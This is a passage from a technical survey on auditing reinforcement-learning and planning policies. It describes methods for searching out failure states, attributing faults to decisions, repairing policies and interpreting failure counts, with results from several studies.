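When an agent plans ahead, people can also check the predictions behind its decisions. Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, with an agent that had learned the strategy game Tug of War. Each player buys buildings that produce soldiers in one of two lanes and tries to destroy one of the opponent's bases.

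The agent decides by searching a tree of predictions. It pairs 20 of its own options with 10 possible replies, predicts the result of each pair, and then looks one step further from each result with 5 options and 3 replies. This gives up to 3,000 predicted outcomes, each with an estimated chance of winning. The researchers built an interface that first shows the line of play the agent rates highest and lets a person expand the alternatives.

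Five people who had helped to develop the system spent about four hours looking for flaws in 13 games the agent had lost. They learned little from early decisions, because nearly every option had the same estimated chance of winning. They then focused on decisions just before a sudden fall in that estimate and on decisions where the estimate varied sharply between options.

They found several predictions that broke the rules of the game. In one, a damaged base regained health, which is impossible. In another, the opponent had two soldiers of a type that none of its buildings could produce. When the agent compared two options in which both players bought buildings only in the top lane, it also predicted different numbers of soldiers in the bottom lane, though the numbers there should have been the same for both options.

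Like Leela's inconsistent ratings, a false prediction doesn't prove a bad decision, because it may lie in a branch of the tree that doesn't affect the agent's choice. To show that the decision was bad, an auditor would have to correct the prediction, check whether the agent then chose differently, and confirm that the new choice led to a better result. The search also covered only lost games, so it can't show how often such errors occur or whether the agent makes them in games it wins.

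Browsing trees by hand is slow, and it depends on someone noticing the error. *Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022) adapts CheckList, a method for testing language software, to agents that search. A tester writes query rules to find suspicious predictions, such as those in which a base gains health, and can also check that a prediction stays the same when it should. In a user study, AI researchers used this method to find previously unknown flaws in a strategy-game agent.

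### Marking when a failure began

Someone reviewing a recorded failure often can't say exactly when it began. A robot that puts a book in the wrong compartment may have begun to fail when it moved towards that compartment, or only when it let go. In *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) therefore ask for an interval instead of an instant. They designed the benchmark to train robots to recover from failures, but an auditor could use the same procedure.

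They recorded a simulated robot arm on 10 household tasks, each at five levels of difficulty. A run counted as a failure if the robot had not finished after 1.5 times the average length of a human demonstration. An annotator then watched the run and labelled it "failure", "no failure" or, if the images were not enough to decide, "uncertain". For a failure, the annotator marked the earliest frame at which it might have begun and a frame by which it had certainly happened. The annotator aimed for an interval of half a second to two seconds between these frames and was instructed to widen it when in doubt.

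A coordinator then decided which cases to release and which to withhold. The quota was five failures for training and eight for testing at each level of each task. Of 1,287 candidates, the coordinator released 629 and withheld 55, including 19 that the annotator had found uncertain. The other 603 received no decision, nearly all because the quotas were already full.

Quotas keep the collection varied, but they also determine how many labelled failures it contains, so that count doesn't show how often the robot fails. While collecting test cases, the researchers found 24 failures among 682 valid runs of one task at the easiest level. All 26 valid runs of another task at the second-hardest level failed. Each task contributed eight failures to the test set. An auditor who wants failure rates also has to keep the number of runs.

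For the training failures, the researchers also checked whether a better outcome was possible. They restored the simulation at ten random frames within each interval and had a person control the robot from there. In 240 of the 245 training failures, the person completed the task from all ten frames, although some frames took several attempts. Each success provides a plan that works from that state, much like those found by the search-based oracles. The researchers did not check the test failures this way, so some may have been unavoidable by the time the interval began.

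### Hindsight and disagreement

The annotator in *FailPoint-X* saw only runs that had already failed, and knowing the outcome can make an ordinary moment look like the start of the failure. Li and colleagues provide some evidence about this. They restarted the same robot policy, without further training, three times from the middle of each test interval. In 240 failures from the three easier levels, the policy completed the task within another minute in 22% of restarts, and it succeeded at least once in 86 of the 240.

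The policy could still succeed from those 86 states, even though it had failed there before. The mistake may have happened after that frame, or the original run may have been unlucky. In either case, one recorded run is not enough to label the state.

Rules written in advance help protect against hindsight bias. The sepsis rules are based on the patient's condition and the dose, not on whether the patient survived. An auditor can protect human reviewers in a similar way by showing them only what the controller could observe at the time and recording their answers before revealing the outcome. In state B of the two-server example, a reviewer who learns only that the job took 11 minutes may blame the policy, while one who sees both backlogs will probably choose the same server as the policy did.

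Hiding a run's ending from reviewers can also make them miss real mistakes, because some decisions look harmless until much later. In one *FailPoint-X* case, the annotator first marked a run as a wrong placement. After three attempts to recover from a frame in the marked interval failed, the label was changed to "wrong object", with an earlier interval. An auditor can allow for such corrections by asking reviewers for a second judgement after they have seen the whole run, and keeping both answers.

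One person carried out the takeovers and made all 756 annotations in *FailPoint-X*, so Li and colleagues give no estimate of how often a second annotator would have agreed. With two or more reviewers, an auditor could count the disagreements, but yes-or-no labels wouldn't show why the reviewers disagreed. One reviewer may be more tolerant, know something the others don't, or have misjudged the situation.

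Asking reviewers to estimate the loss separates some causes of disagreement. If two reviewers of the dispatcher both say that a choice wasted about 12 seconds but only one calls it a mistake, they differ in how much loss they tolerate, and the auditor can apply the same margin to both estimates. If one says 12 seconds and the other says 3 minutes, they disagree about the facts, and the auditor should look for missing information or run the alternative before labelling the state.

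## Searching for states worth labelling

Labelling a state takes a search, extra runs or an expert's time, so an auditor wants to choose states where a mistake is likely. Drawing states at random is the simplest way to get candidates, but most of them are of little use.

In Cart Pole, a run fails once the pole leans more than 12°. Almost any trained controller will balance a pole that starts nearly upright and still, and no controller can save one that starts at 11.9° and is falling fast, so an auditor learns little about a particular controller from either start. An auditor who draws starts from a narrow range gets mostly easy ones, and widening the range adds impossible ones.

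Lin and colleagues chose ranges of starting states that were all solvable, then ran 100,000 random tests on each of four trained agents. They found 226 failures in Cart Pole, 164 in a moon-landing task, 56 in Mountain Car and 112 in a walking humanoid. The rates are low partly because the researchers retrained each agent until it had at least one failure but fewer than 500. Even so, a tester would need about 1,800 random runs on average to find one failure in Mountain Car.

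### A fuzzer for planning policies

Steinmetz and colleagues generate candidates by taking short random walks from states they already have. Their fuzzer works as follows:

1. Start a pool that contains only the task's initial state. Repeat the remaining steps until the pool holds 200 states or five hours have passed.
2. Pick a state from the pool at random, and a walk length of one to five steps.
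3. At each step, list the possible actions and discard any that a quick test shows to lead to a dead end.
4. Choose one of the remaining actions, either with equal probabilities or with a bias, and apply it.
5. Add the state at the end of the walk to the pool. If the novelty filter is on, add it only if it passes the filter.

Each walk can start from any state in the pool, so the pool can spread much further than five steps from the initial state.

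With the bias on, the fuzzer runs the audited policy from every state that the next action could lead to, and weights each action by the length of the resulting plan. If three actions lead to plans of 10, 30 and 60 steps, the fuzzer picks them with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%. If the policy never reaches the goal after an action, the fuzzer immediately submits the resulting state to the pool and gives the action a weight of zero. The walk then continues elsewhere, which helps keep the pool from filling with neighbouring failures.

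A long plan is only a hint that something is wrong, so an oracle still has to check each state in the pool.

The novelty filter accepts a state only if it contains a value, or a pair of values, that no state in the pool contains. Suppose the pool has one state with the robot in room 1 and the ball in room 2, and another with the two swapped. A state with both in room 1 passes because that pair is new, even though each value has occurred before. Requiring a single new value was too strict in many tasks, and checking for new combinations of three or more was too slow.

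The table shows the average percentage of pool states that were avoidable failures, with the bias off and on. It also shows how many separate *regions* these failures formed, with the filter off and on. A region is a set of bad states connected by actions.

| Domain | Failures, bias off | Failures, bias on | Regions, filter off | Regions, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 8.5% | 64.4% | 4.4 | 7.6 |
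| Satellite | 16.9% | 85.7% | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| Scanalyzer | 4.0% | 28.5% | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| Transport | 17.7% | 50.9% | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| VisitAll | 79.9% | 86.9% | 6.3 | 9.5 |
| Matching Blocksworld | 5.9% | 1.1% | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The bias made a large difference in most domains. Some of the increase probably comes from the shortcut that adds failing states directly to the pool, since the fuzzer checks every neighbour along the walk. As with other targeted searches, these shares do not measure how often the policy fails in ordinary use.

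In Matching Blocksworld, the bias made the search worse, probably because the quick test missed dead ends. The policy reached the goal from only 8 of the 139 states in the average pool, and nearly all the others were dead ends.

The filter had little effect on the share of failures but usually made them more varied. In Transport, without the filter, 56.2% of the pool states were avoidable failures, but they formed only 1.1 regions on average. With the filter, the share fell to 50.9% and the average number of regions rose to 5.7.

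The biased search was slower to find its first bad states because it had to run the policy from every neighbour. Steinmetz and colleagues tracked the searches on four tasks for up to 48 hours. The biased search tended to overtake the unbiased one eventually, but useful results took hours.

### Learning to predict failures

Running the policy from every neighbour may take too long in a slow simulator. Uesato and colleagues proposed using the agent's training history to predict where it would fail, then testing only the candidates most likely to produce a failure. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) developed this idea into a search tool called Indago.

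Each training run starts from a *configuration*, the settings for its initial conditions. In a parking task, these are the target space, the positions of the parked cars, and the agent's position and heading. The training log records whether the agent succeeded. Indago discards the earliest runs, when the agent failed in nearly every configuration, and trains a small neural network on the rest to predict failure from the configuration.

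The search then changes a configuration step by step to raise the network's predicted chance of failure. The network's gradients show which setting most influences the prediction and in which direction to change it. The search can start from a random configuration or a recorded failure, and only the final configuration is run in the simulator.

The predictor was not very accurate. In the parking task, 24% of the configurations it flagged were failures, and it flagged 17% of all failures. But an inaccurate predictor can still be much better than chance when failures are rare. The table shows the average number of failures among 100 tested configurations. Both Indago searches started from recorded failures.

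| Method | Parking | Walking humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random configurations | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest-scoring of many random configurations | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Indago, hill climbing | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Indago, genetic algorithm | 27 | 4 | 42 |

Hill climbing repeatedly moves to the best nearby variant, while the genetic algorithm combines and changes a population of configurations. The genetic algorithm found more failures, but they were more alike. When Biagiola and Tonella grouped the failing parking configurations by similarity, the genetic algorithm's 27 failures covered 55% of the groups, while hill climbing's 13 covered all of them.

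They also continued training the agents on the failing configurations. The agents learned to succeed in all of them, which is good evidence that the original failures were avoidable.

Replaying the failures from the training log is much simpler than Indago and did better in the parking task, where it produced 31 failures. It produced only 1 in the humanoid task and 13 in driving. Replay's success depends on how well the old failures still match the final agent. Biagiola and Tonella also tested agents trained in easier environments, and replay then found only 1 or 2 failures per task. A version of Indago that predicts how close a run comes to failing found 3 in parking, 12 in the humanoid task and 10 in driving.

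### Predicting the whole run

Indago's predictor predicts the result from the configuration alone. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMTEST*, use the step-by-step records that training also produces to build a *world model*, a neural network that predicts how a situation develops. It predicts the agent's next action, the resulting observation and reward, whether the run ends, and whether it ends in failure.

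For a new configuration, DreamTest generates several imagined runs without using the simulator or the agent itself. It can't be sure when an imagined run would end, so it weights each step's failure prediction by the probability that the run ends there:

score = Σ P(run ends at step t) × P(failure if it ends at step t)

Suppose an imagined run has a 20% chance of ending early, where failure is 90% likely, and an 80% chance of ending later, where failure is 10% likely. Its score is 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26. DreamTest averages these scores over the imagined runs and ranks configurations by the average. The score isn't a reliable estimate of the failure rate, because Xu and colleagues deliberately overrepresented failures in the training data.

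They measured ranking quality by the area under the precision–recall curve. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores the same as the failure rate. They then used each predictor to guide a search and ran the 50 resulting configurations. The table compares DreamTest with the best result from older predictors, including Indago's.

| Task | Score of random ranking | Best older predictor | DreamTest | New failures, best older | New failures, DreamTest |
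|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 0.014 | 0.061 | 0.120 | 11.2 | 14.5 |
| Walking humanoid | 0.066 | 0.177 | 0.198 | 17.6 | 21.5 |
| Driving | 0.128 | 0.304 | 0.422 | 6.8 | 12.2 |

DreamTest did best in all three tasks, but its lead in the humanoid task could be due to chance. In that task, a simple classifier that used the same world model's representation of the configuration, without imagining a run, did almost as well on the original training labels. The starting posture probably determines much of the outcome. In driving, however, removing the imagined runs cut the ranking score on the original labels from 0.393 to 0.177.

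The search results come from groups of ten predictors, paired with whichever search method worked best. With DreamTest, hill climbing found 14.5 new failures in parking, while testing the highest-ranked candidates found 6.6. In driving, hill climbing found 4.7 and testing the highest-ranked candidates found 12.2. Auditors have to choose a method before knowing which will work better, so they may find fewer failures than the table shows.

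### Outdated labels and repeated failures

Xu and colleagues also identify two problems with how researchers had evaluated such searches. The first is that labels recorded during training may no longer be true of the final agent. Failures were rare in the parking task, so only 2.0% of all labels changed when the team reran the configurations with the final agent, but 71 of the roughly 120 recorded failures had become successes. About 60% of the recorded failures also disappeared in the humanoid task, and nearly 40% in driving.

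In the humanoid task, 439 labels changed from failure to success and 406 changed from success to failure, so the agent's improvement can't be the only explanation for the changes. Chance probably played a part, because the simulator isn't fully repeatable. For an audit, the labels should therefore come from repeated runs of the version due to be deployed.

The second problem is that a search starting from known failures may return those same failures. In driving, the genetic algorithm guided by DreamTest proposed 50 configurations, of which 36.8 failed on average. Of those, 33.0 were exact copies of failures in the training log and only 3.8 were new. Xu and colleagues suggest that the search never left the area around a known failure because the predictor recognised that area so well.

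A known failure that still occurs is a valid labelled case. An auditor can rerun known failures before searching, keep those that still occur, and exclude them from the count of failures the search found.

### Whether looking for novelty finds more failures

A search can avoid returning to the same place by favouring unfamiliar behaviour. MDPFuzz, which Pang and colleagues introduced in 2022, fits a statistical model to the results of earlier tests and favours inputs whose results are unlikely under that model. This is a form of *coverage guidance*, which directs tests towards behaviour that earlier tests have not covered. Pang and colleagues compared how many failures MDPFuzz found in twelve hours with and without this guidance, and concluded that the guidance helped.

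Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, reached the opposite conclusion. They rebuilt the program, repeated the four original case studies, added three more and tried different settings for the guidance. In most cases, the version without coverage guidance found more failures. (Lin and colleagues cite the replication as having verified that the guidance is effective, which is not what it concluded.)

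The guidance can also take up time that could be spent running tests. In the humanoid task, Lin and colleagues found that MDPFuzz needed about 553 seconds to analyse a single test case, so they turned the guidance off.

Mazouni and colleagues show that MDPFuzz's guidance is a poor way to increase the number of failures, but a count of failures doesn't show whether the guidance makes them more varied. The novelty filter in the planning fuzzer produced more varied failures without producing a higher share of them.

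### The shape of failure regions

An auditor can also use knowledge of the task to choose which states to test. In Cart Pole, starting states far from the upright, central position are harder. In Mountain Car, where a car has to build up speed to leave a valley, the hardest starting state should be standing still at the bottom. Lin and colleagues' method, Prior Random Testing (PRT), first tests the areas expected to be hard and otherwise spreads its tests evenly.

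PRT places each new test where earlier tests are sparse. Suppose a setting runs from 0 to 1, with tests at 0.3 and 0.8. The midpoint is 0.25 from the nearest test and 0 is 0.3 from it, so the next test goes near 0. With several settings, PRT chooses one value at a time, and after each choice it considers only the earlier tests close to that value. PRT tends to test the edges first, which suits Cart Pole. The version used for Mountain Car swaps the edges and the middle.

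The table shows the average number of tests before the first failure.

| Method | Cart Pole | Moon landing | Mountain Car | Walking humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRT | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |

PRT was much faster than random testing, even in Mountain Car, where the failures were some distance from the expected spot. MDPFuzz, which also uses reward to choose tests, was faster still in Mountain Car because low rewards surrounded the failures and led the search towards them. But its count of runs appears to leave out the 2,000 random passing runs it was given as a starting point. At Mountain Car's failure rate, 2,000 random tests would have about a two-in-three chance of including a failure.

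Lin and colleagues then used PRT to map failures in agents trained with eight different algorithms. They left out the humanoid because its 47 settings would give about 140 trillion combinations even with only two values each. In the other three tasks, they found solid blocks of failures roughly where they expected difficulty, across different training algorithms. They also found isolated failures elsewhere.

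Searching near a known failure will turn up many more if it belongs to a block of failures, but it won't help find an isolated one. Concentrating on early finds can also miss other blocks. One method, which created new tests by modifying failures it had already found, missed a group of Cart Pole failures near the left edge of the starting range, and the researchers report that more tests would be unlikely to help. An audit therefore needs some evenly spread tests as well as a targeted search.

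### From a list of failures to a test set

A search may return hundreds of bad states that all come from the same mistake. If the two-server dispatcher picks the slow server whenever that server is idle, it chooses badly when the fast server's backlog is under three minutes. Recording the backlog in tenths of a minute gives 30 bad states, while recording it in seconds gives 180 for the same policy. The number of bad states is therefore a poor measure of how many distinct faults the policy has.

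Counting regions avoids this, since all those states form one region. In tasks where states have no convenient links, researchers group failures by what the agent did. Biagiola and Tonella compared the car's path or the robot's height over time. The result depends on the number of groups, so Xu and colleagues compared methods using every number from 2 to 40. In driving, when each method tested its highest-ranked candidates, several older predictors covered more groups than DreamTest when the groups were broad, but DreamTest covered more when they were narrow.

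Regions and groups do not correspond exactly to mistakes, because the same mistake can occur in several unconnected regions and two different mistakes can produce the same crash. Keeping a few cases from each region, including the case with the largest value gap, is safer than keeping only one.

Failures found by testing one policy may also be of little use for testing the next version. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* selects cases that are likely to remain useful by running several different policies from each one. If m policies attempt a case, its difficulty is

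number of failures ÷ m, provided that at least one policy succeeds,

and zero otherwise. With five policies, a case that four of them fail scores 0.8. A case that all five pass scores zero, and so does one that all five fail. The score therefore removes both easy cases and those that look hopeless.

To keep the selection varied, the method places each case in a grid according to two measurements of how the policies behaved. Each cell keeps only its most difficult case, so many similar failures can't displace a rare one in another cell. In the study, the resulting test sets exposed more weaknesses than cases selected with a single policy. However, each candidate requires m runs instead of one.

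A high score shows that a case is difficult for the selected policies, but the auditor still has to run the audited policy on it to find out whether it fails. As with hand-built references, the five policies may all fail on a solvable case, which the method then scores zero and discards. Adding a sixth policy that succeeds would raise the score to 5/6, making the case one of the hardest in the set. The auditor can instead set aside the cases that every policy fails and give them to a search planner, which may find a plan that solves some of them.

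## From a bad state to the decision that caused it

A search can find hundreds of confirmed bad states without showing the auditor which of the policy's decisions to change. The value gap at a state reflects all the policy's decisions from that state onwards, so the policy may choose well in a bad state and make its mistake much later.

*Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that accelerates towards a wall. Every earlier state in that run is a bug too, including one 27 steps earlier, when the car was turning a corner. One bad decision can therefore produce dozens of bad states.

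### Dividing a value gap among decisions

An auditor who knows V* can work out how much each decision contributed. Suppose that nothing is random and there is no discounting. If the policy moves from state sₜ to sₜ₊₁ and collects reward rₜ, the action gap of that step is

V*(sₜ) − rₜ − V*(sₜ₊₁).

Adding these up over T steps cancels the values in between:

sum of action gaps = V*(s₀) − (total reward) − V*(s_T).

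If the run ends at s_T, no reward remains, so the last term is zero and the sum equals the value gap of the first state. In the two-server example, suppose a dispatcher chooses correctly in state B and reaches state A an hour later. Its action gaps are 0 in B and 3 minutes in A, so B has a value gap of 3 minutes, all caused by the decision in A.

This accounting fails if the run never ends, as in the two-state cycle from Steinmetz and colleagues. There, action b reaches the goal from either state, but the policy always picks action a, which leads to the other state.

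If reaching the goal is worth 1, the value gap is 1, but the action gaps add up to zero because the goal is always one step away. With a discount, the action gaps would reflect the loss. For example, with γ = 0.9, a one-step detour lowers the achievable value from 1 to 0.9, so every a has an action gap of 0.1.

An auditor can therefore use a label on a state to see whether something avoidable goes wrong from there on, and an engineer can use a label on a decision to see whether that choice lost anything. Neither label can replace the other, because in the cycle both states are bad but neither decision is, and in the car's run many states are bad because of one decision.

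### The step that makes danger unavoidable

Steinmetz and colleagues left finding the decision that caused a bad state to future work. Jain and colleagues studied this problem for safety violations, in planning tasks where an action can have several possible outcomes. They call a state safe if some policy can avoid forbidden states, such as crashes, from there on, whatever the outcomes of its actions. A policy commits a fault when it is in a safe state and chooses an action that has an unsafe state among its possible outcomes.

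In one group of their tasks, a truck drives along a line, changes its speed by one unit at a time and must not pass the end. Suppose that in each step the truck first adjusts its speed and then moves that many cells. At speed 2 with 5 cells left, it accelerates to 3, which leaves 2 cells. It then brakes to 2, which uses up those cells, and then to 1, which takes it past the end. If it had stayed at speed 2, it would have had 3 cells left and could have stopped in time. The fault is therefore the acceleration, even though the truck is braking as hard as it can when it passes the end.

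With this definition, every avoidable accident has a fault. The run starts in a safe state and ends in a forbidden one, so it must have a last safe state, and the policy's decision there is a fault. The cycle is not a problem, because a truck that goes round it forever stays safe. When outcomes vary, a run can contain several faults, since the truck may make a dangerous decision, happen to return to a safe state, and make another dangerous decision later.

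The definition does not account for how likely each outcome is. If the truck's brakes could fail at any step, then in the worst case they would fail every time, so every moving truck would be unsafe and the fault would move back to the decision to set off. That is reasonable for some hazards, but it also means a sensible decision can be classed as a fault because of a one-in-a-million outcome.

To label a fault, the auditor has to prove that the state before the decision is safe and that some state after it is not. The search that Jain and colleagues developed for this, TarjanSafe, works as follows:

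1. Try the available actions one at a time. An action is acceptable only if all its possible outcomes are safe, so check each outcome in the same way.
2. If every action fails, record the state as unsafe.
3. If the search returns to a state it is still checking, treat the loop as provisionally safe, and record the result only once the state where the loop began is settled.

The auditor applies this search to the states of an unsafe run in reverse order, starting from the accident, so results for late states are available when the search reaches earlier ones.

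Jain and colleagues tested neural policies on tasks that included sliding puzzles, the truck and balancing a pole. Their algorithms decided whether a state was a bug within a fraction of a second in almost all cases. This takes much less computation than looking for better plans under a cost objective, because the search can ignore the goal except as a place to stop. TarjanSafe found at least one fault in 86% of the unsafe runs, and almost always exactly one. The other runs may have started in states that were already unsafe, or the search may have hit its limits, but Jain and colleagues don't report how many runs fall into each group.

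The hard part was proving that no safe policy exists, just as search planners had difficulty showing that a task was impossible. A version that needs less computation limits how many times the alternative policy can depart from the audited one in any run. With a limit of one, it can show that correcting a single decision per run would have prevented the accident. But it may also mark a decision as a fault when two later corrections would still have prevented the accident.

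TarjanSafe's speed also depends on the task. Schmalz and Jain (2026) proved in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* that TarjanSafe's running time can grow exponentially with the number of states. Their replacement, iPI, avoids this exponential growth and is about as fast on the tasks that suit TarjanSafe.

### Replaying a state with a different action

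Many simulators are too complex for such proofs, but an auditor can often restore a state, force a different action and let the same controller finish the run. If Q^π(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a and then following the audited policy π, replay measures

Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s).

The action gap and replay can disagree because the action gap assumes that an optimal policy takes over afterwards. In the cycle, replacing either a with b reaches the goal, so replay identifies both decisions even though their action gaps are zero. Replay can also miss a fault. If the truck holds its speed but the policy accelerates one step later, the truck still goes over the end, so the first acceleration looks harmless.

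*AeroRSI* (2026), a study of drones that navigate by camera and verbal instructions, found the same dependence in practice. At most of the decision points accepted in the first round, the action that had led to a crash under the original policy led to a completed flight when the retrained policy took over. The method therefore rechecks its repairs every round with the current policy. It also has to follow each replay to the end. In one case, a sharp turn left the drone about 6 metres behind the alternatives after two actions, but the alternatives led to a collision with a palm tree, and only the turn led to a completed flight.

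Replaying every decision in a long run takes a lot of computation, so it helps to narrow the candidates first. *Recursive Self-Improvement of Visuomotor Policies through Local Recovery Supervision* (2026) uses a model to do this for robots. The model views about one image per second of a failed run, plus extra images wherever the motion or grip changes, and then examines the suspicious interval closely. Each repair attempt starts from the state just before the action. The model can look at later images, but it must justify each starting point with evidence available by that moment, which gives some protection against hindsight.

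Li (2026), in *When Is a Learned Command Adapter Worth It?*, used replay to test whether a second program should adjust a walking robot's speed commands to the situation, while a fixed controller turns those commands into joint movements. Li restored 480 states of a simulated four-legged robot, taken from ten independent groups of runs. From each state, the robot briefly received its usual command at 75%, 90% or 100% strength before returning to the usual command. The best strength was the one that needed the least mechanical work, provided the robot was no less successful and took at most 10% longer.

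Always making the best choice would have saved 5.2% of the work. A learned selector, tested on groups of runs that it had not trained on, agreed with the best choice in 46.3% of states but saved only 0.68%. It changed the command in only 13.3% of states, so at least 33 of the 46.3 percentage points came from states where leaving the command unchanged was best. Disagreements also count equally in the agreement rate whether they add almost no work or a lot, so an auditor should report the extra work as well.

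Making the same changes equally often in random states would have saved 0.13%. About 0.55% therefore came from matching the command to the state. The 5.2% may also be impossible for any controller to achieve, because it relies on knowing how each replay turned out, which may depend on details the robot can't observe.

Li then ran a larger audit with 960 states in each of four settings, and added changes of heading and turning speed. The evidence did not justify deploying the selector in any setting. On a humanoid robot, the selector saved 0.16% compared with the usual command but did 0.35% worse than a fixed command at 90% strength. Comparing it only with the usual command would have made it look like a small improvement.

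### When the machine does something else

All these methods assume that the machine carried out the action the policy chose. If the policy chooses "left" and a broken motor pushes right, the policy is not responsible for that step. *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems* (Natan, Stern and Kalech, 2026) sets out the problem of detecting such malfunctions from a record of the run. A diagnosis program receives the policy, a simulator and the observed states, and gives a score from 0 to 1 for how well the observations fit normal operation. If the score is at or below a threshold, the program has to identify which actions went wrong.

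Diagnosis is simplest when nothing is random and the record is complete. The program computes the policy's action in each state, simulates the next state and compares it with the observed one. On slippery ground, an unexpected position may be due to chance, and if some states are missing from the record, several explanations may fit. A motor that fails only sometimes is harder to diagnose than one that always fails, because the program has to consider at every step both that the motor worked and that it failed.

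Natan and colleagues provide recorded runs from seven standard environments, in which they replaced some of the policy's actions with others. They don't test a diagnosis algorithm on these runs, so they provide a definition and test data but not a working method. In an audit, the blame for an accident can depend on whether the task description includes the malfunction. If it lists brake failure as a possible outcome, a policy that doesn't allow for brake failure commits a fault in Jain and colleagues' sense. If it doesn't, the same accident is attributed to the brakes.

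### Training on the states that went wrong

An engineer can use the bad states or faulty decisions found in an audit to make repairs. REGUARD's corrective rules leave the network unchanged, while other methods change the policy itself. In *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025) used bad states as starting points for training.

Before training, they generated 500 or 1,000 pairs of states in which one state was easier than the other. They tested the policy on these pairs after every 2% of training. If it did worse from the easier state in each of several runs, they added that state to a collection. A state added after several tests appeared several times in the collection, so training used it more often.

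Training runs started either from this collection or from an ordinary starting state. The probability of using the collection was

p = α(1 − Δ),

where Δ is the average change in reward from one run to the next, as a fraction of the highest reward, and α was 0.5 in most tasks. With rewards of 80, 100 and 90, the changes are 0.2 and 0.1, so Δ is 0.15 and p is 0.425. When rewards fluctuate more, p falls and training returns to ordinary starting states.

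Eniser and colleagues compared policies trained with and without this method that earned similar rewards. The number of bad states fell clearly in Highway and LunarLander and slightly in two grid tasks. Results were mixed in BipedalWalker and in a task about crossing a road junction. The method also produced high-reward policies somewhat less often. Eniser and colleagues suspect that in difficult tasks, a policy trained on bad states quickly forgets how to handle ordinary ones, and training goes back and forth without progress.

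Even the clear successes may overstate the improvement, because the bad states were counted on the same pairs that supplied the training states. The policy may have learned those states without getting better at similar ones. Eniser and colleagues warn of this overfitting when there are few bad states, and they lowered α to 0.35 in one task to limit it.

### Repairing failures without breaking what worked

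An engineer can also protect the good states explicitly. In *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) divided the possible starting states into small regions. For each region, they used a verifier to try to prove that the controller succeeds from every state in it. They also ran the controller from 100 random states in the region and marked the region as failing if any run failed.

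The method makes small random changes to the network's weights and tends to keep those that improve its performance in a failing region. It rejects any change that makes a sampled state in a protected region fail. Once all 100 sampled states in a failing region succeed, that region becomes protected too. The table compares this method with the same kind of random search without protection, for an underwater vehicle that follows a pipe and for Mountain Car.

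| | Vehicle, unprotected | Vehicle, protected | Mountain Car, unprotected | Mountain Car, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing regions before repair | 896 | 896 | 523 | 523 |
| Failing regions repaired | 730 | 730 | 189 | 123 |
| Verified regions lost | 9 | 0 | 29 | 0 |

Protection cost nothing in the vehicle task, but in Mountain Car it reduced the number of repaired regions by about a third.

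It also covered only the regions that the verifier had approved at the start or that the method had since repaired, so other regions could get worse even if no verified region was lost. In the vehicle task, 963 of the 2,000 regions were neither verified nor known to fail, and Mountain Car had 11 such regions. Repairing 123 of the 523 failing regions in Mountain Car should have left 400, but Lu and colleagues report 410. No verified region was lost, so unless one of the figures is wrong, 10 of the 11 unprotected regions began to fail.

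The claim that a region is "repaired" is also limited, because Lu and colleagues judged the repair on the same 100 states that guided it. A region can pass even if the policy still fails in states between those samples.

### Measuring the improvement

A repair can look more successful than it is. Suppose the two-server dispatcher picks the slow server whenever that server is idle, and the auditor has labelled this a mistake when the fast server's backlog is 0, 1 or 2 minutes. After retraining, the dispatcher chooses correctly in all three cases. It may have learned only those cases and still choose badly when the backlog is half a minute. The auditor can discover this only by testing a case that was not used in the repair.

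Held-out cases need to come from different regions or different runs, as in Li's tests, because a backlog of 1.01 minutes is hardly a new case if training included 1 minute. Even good held-out cases can miss new mistakes. Suppose the retrained dispatcher always picks the fast server. It passes every case in which the old policy wrongly chose the slow server, including the held-out ones. But when the fast server has a 10-minute backlog and the slow one is idle, the job takes 11 minutes instead of 4. The old policy chose correctly there, so a collection of its mistakes doesn't contain that state.

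Finding failures in a repaired policy requires a new search of that policy. For a fair comparison, the auditor should search the old and new versions with the same method and the same computing time. He and colleagues ran a new search for safety failures on their retrained Acrobot agent, which gives better evidence of improvement than the agent's success on the states used for retraining.

The auditor can keep some of the old labels. A better plan from a state is still a valid comparison after the repair, so the auditor only needs to run the new policy from that state and compare the results. Replay labels on individual decisions need checking again, because a different policy now finishes the run. If the engineer trains on the failures from the new search, those become training cases too, and the next version needs another search.

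## What a score on labelled cases says about reliability

Suppose a search of the two-server dispatcher produces 100 labelled cases, and the dispatcher handles 60 of them badly. An auditor might report that the dispatcher errs in one particular state, that it errs on 60% of the test cases, or that it errs on 60% of the jobs it handles in use. Each claim needs different evidence, and the last is almost certainly false.

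A confirmed case proves that the policy errs in that state. The proof is a better plan that anyone can replay, so it holds whether the state came from a log, an expert or a search.

The 60% failure rate depends on how the auditor put the test set together. A dispatcher that picks the slow server whenever that server is idle has 30 or 180 bad states, depending on how finely the auditor records the backlog. If the auditor adds 20 correctly handled states to each set, the same dispatcher fails 30 of 50 cases (60%) or 180 of 200 (90%).

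To predict how often the dispatcher will err, the auditor also has to know how often each state arises in use. A list of labelled cases doesn't contain that information.

### What a mistake costs in use

In a run that ends, the action gaps add up to the value gap of the first state. Discounting extends this result to runs that never end. The action gap at step t is now

gₜ = V*(sₜ) − rₜ − γV*(sₜ₊₁).

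Multiplying each gap by γᵗ and adding them up cancels all the values except the first:

g₀ + γg₁ + γ²g₂ + … = V*(s₀) − (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …).

Averaged over the random outcomes, the right-hand side is the value gap of the starting state. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), so

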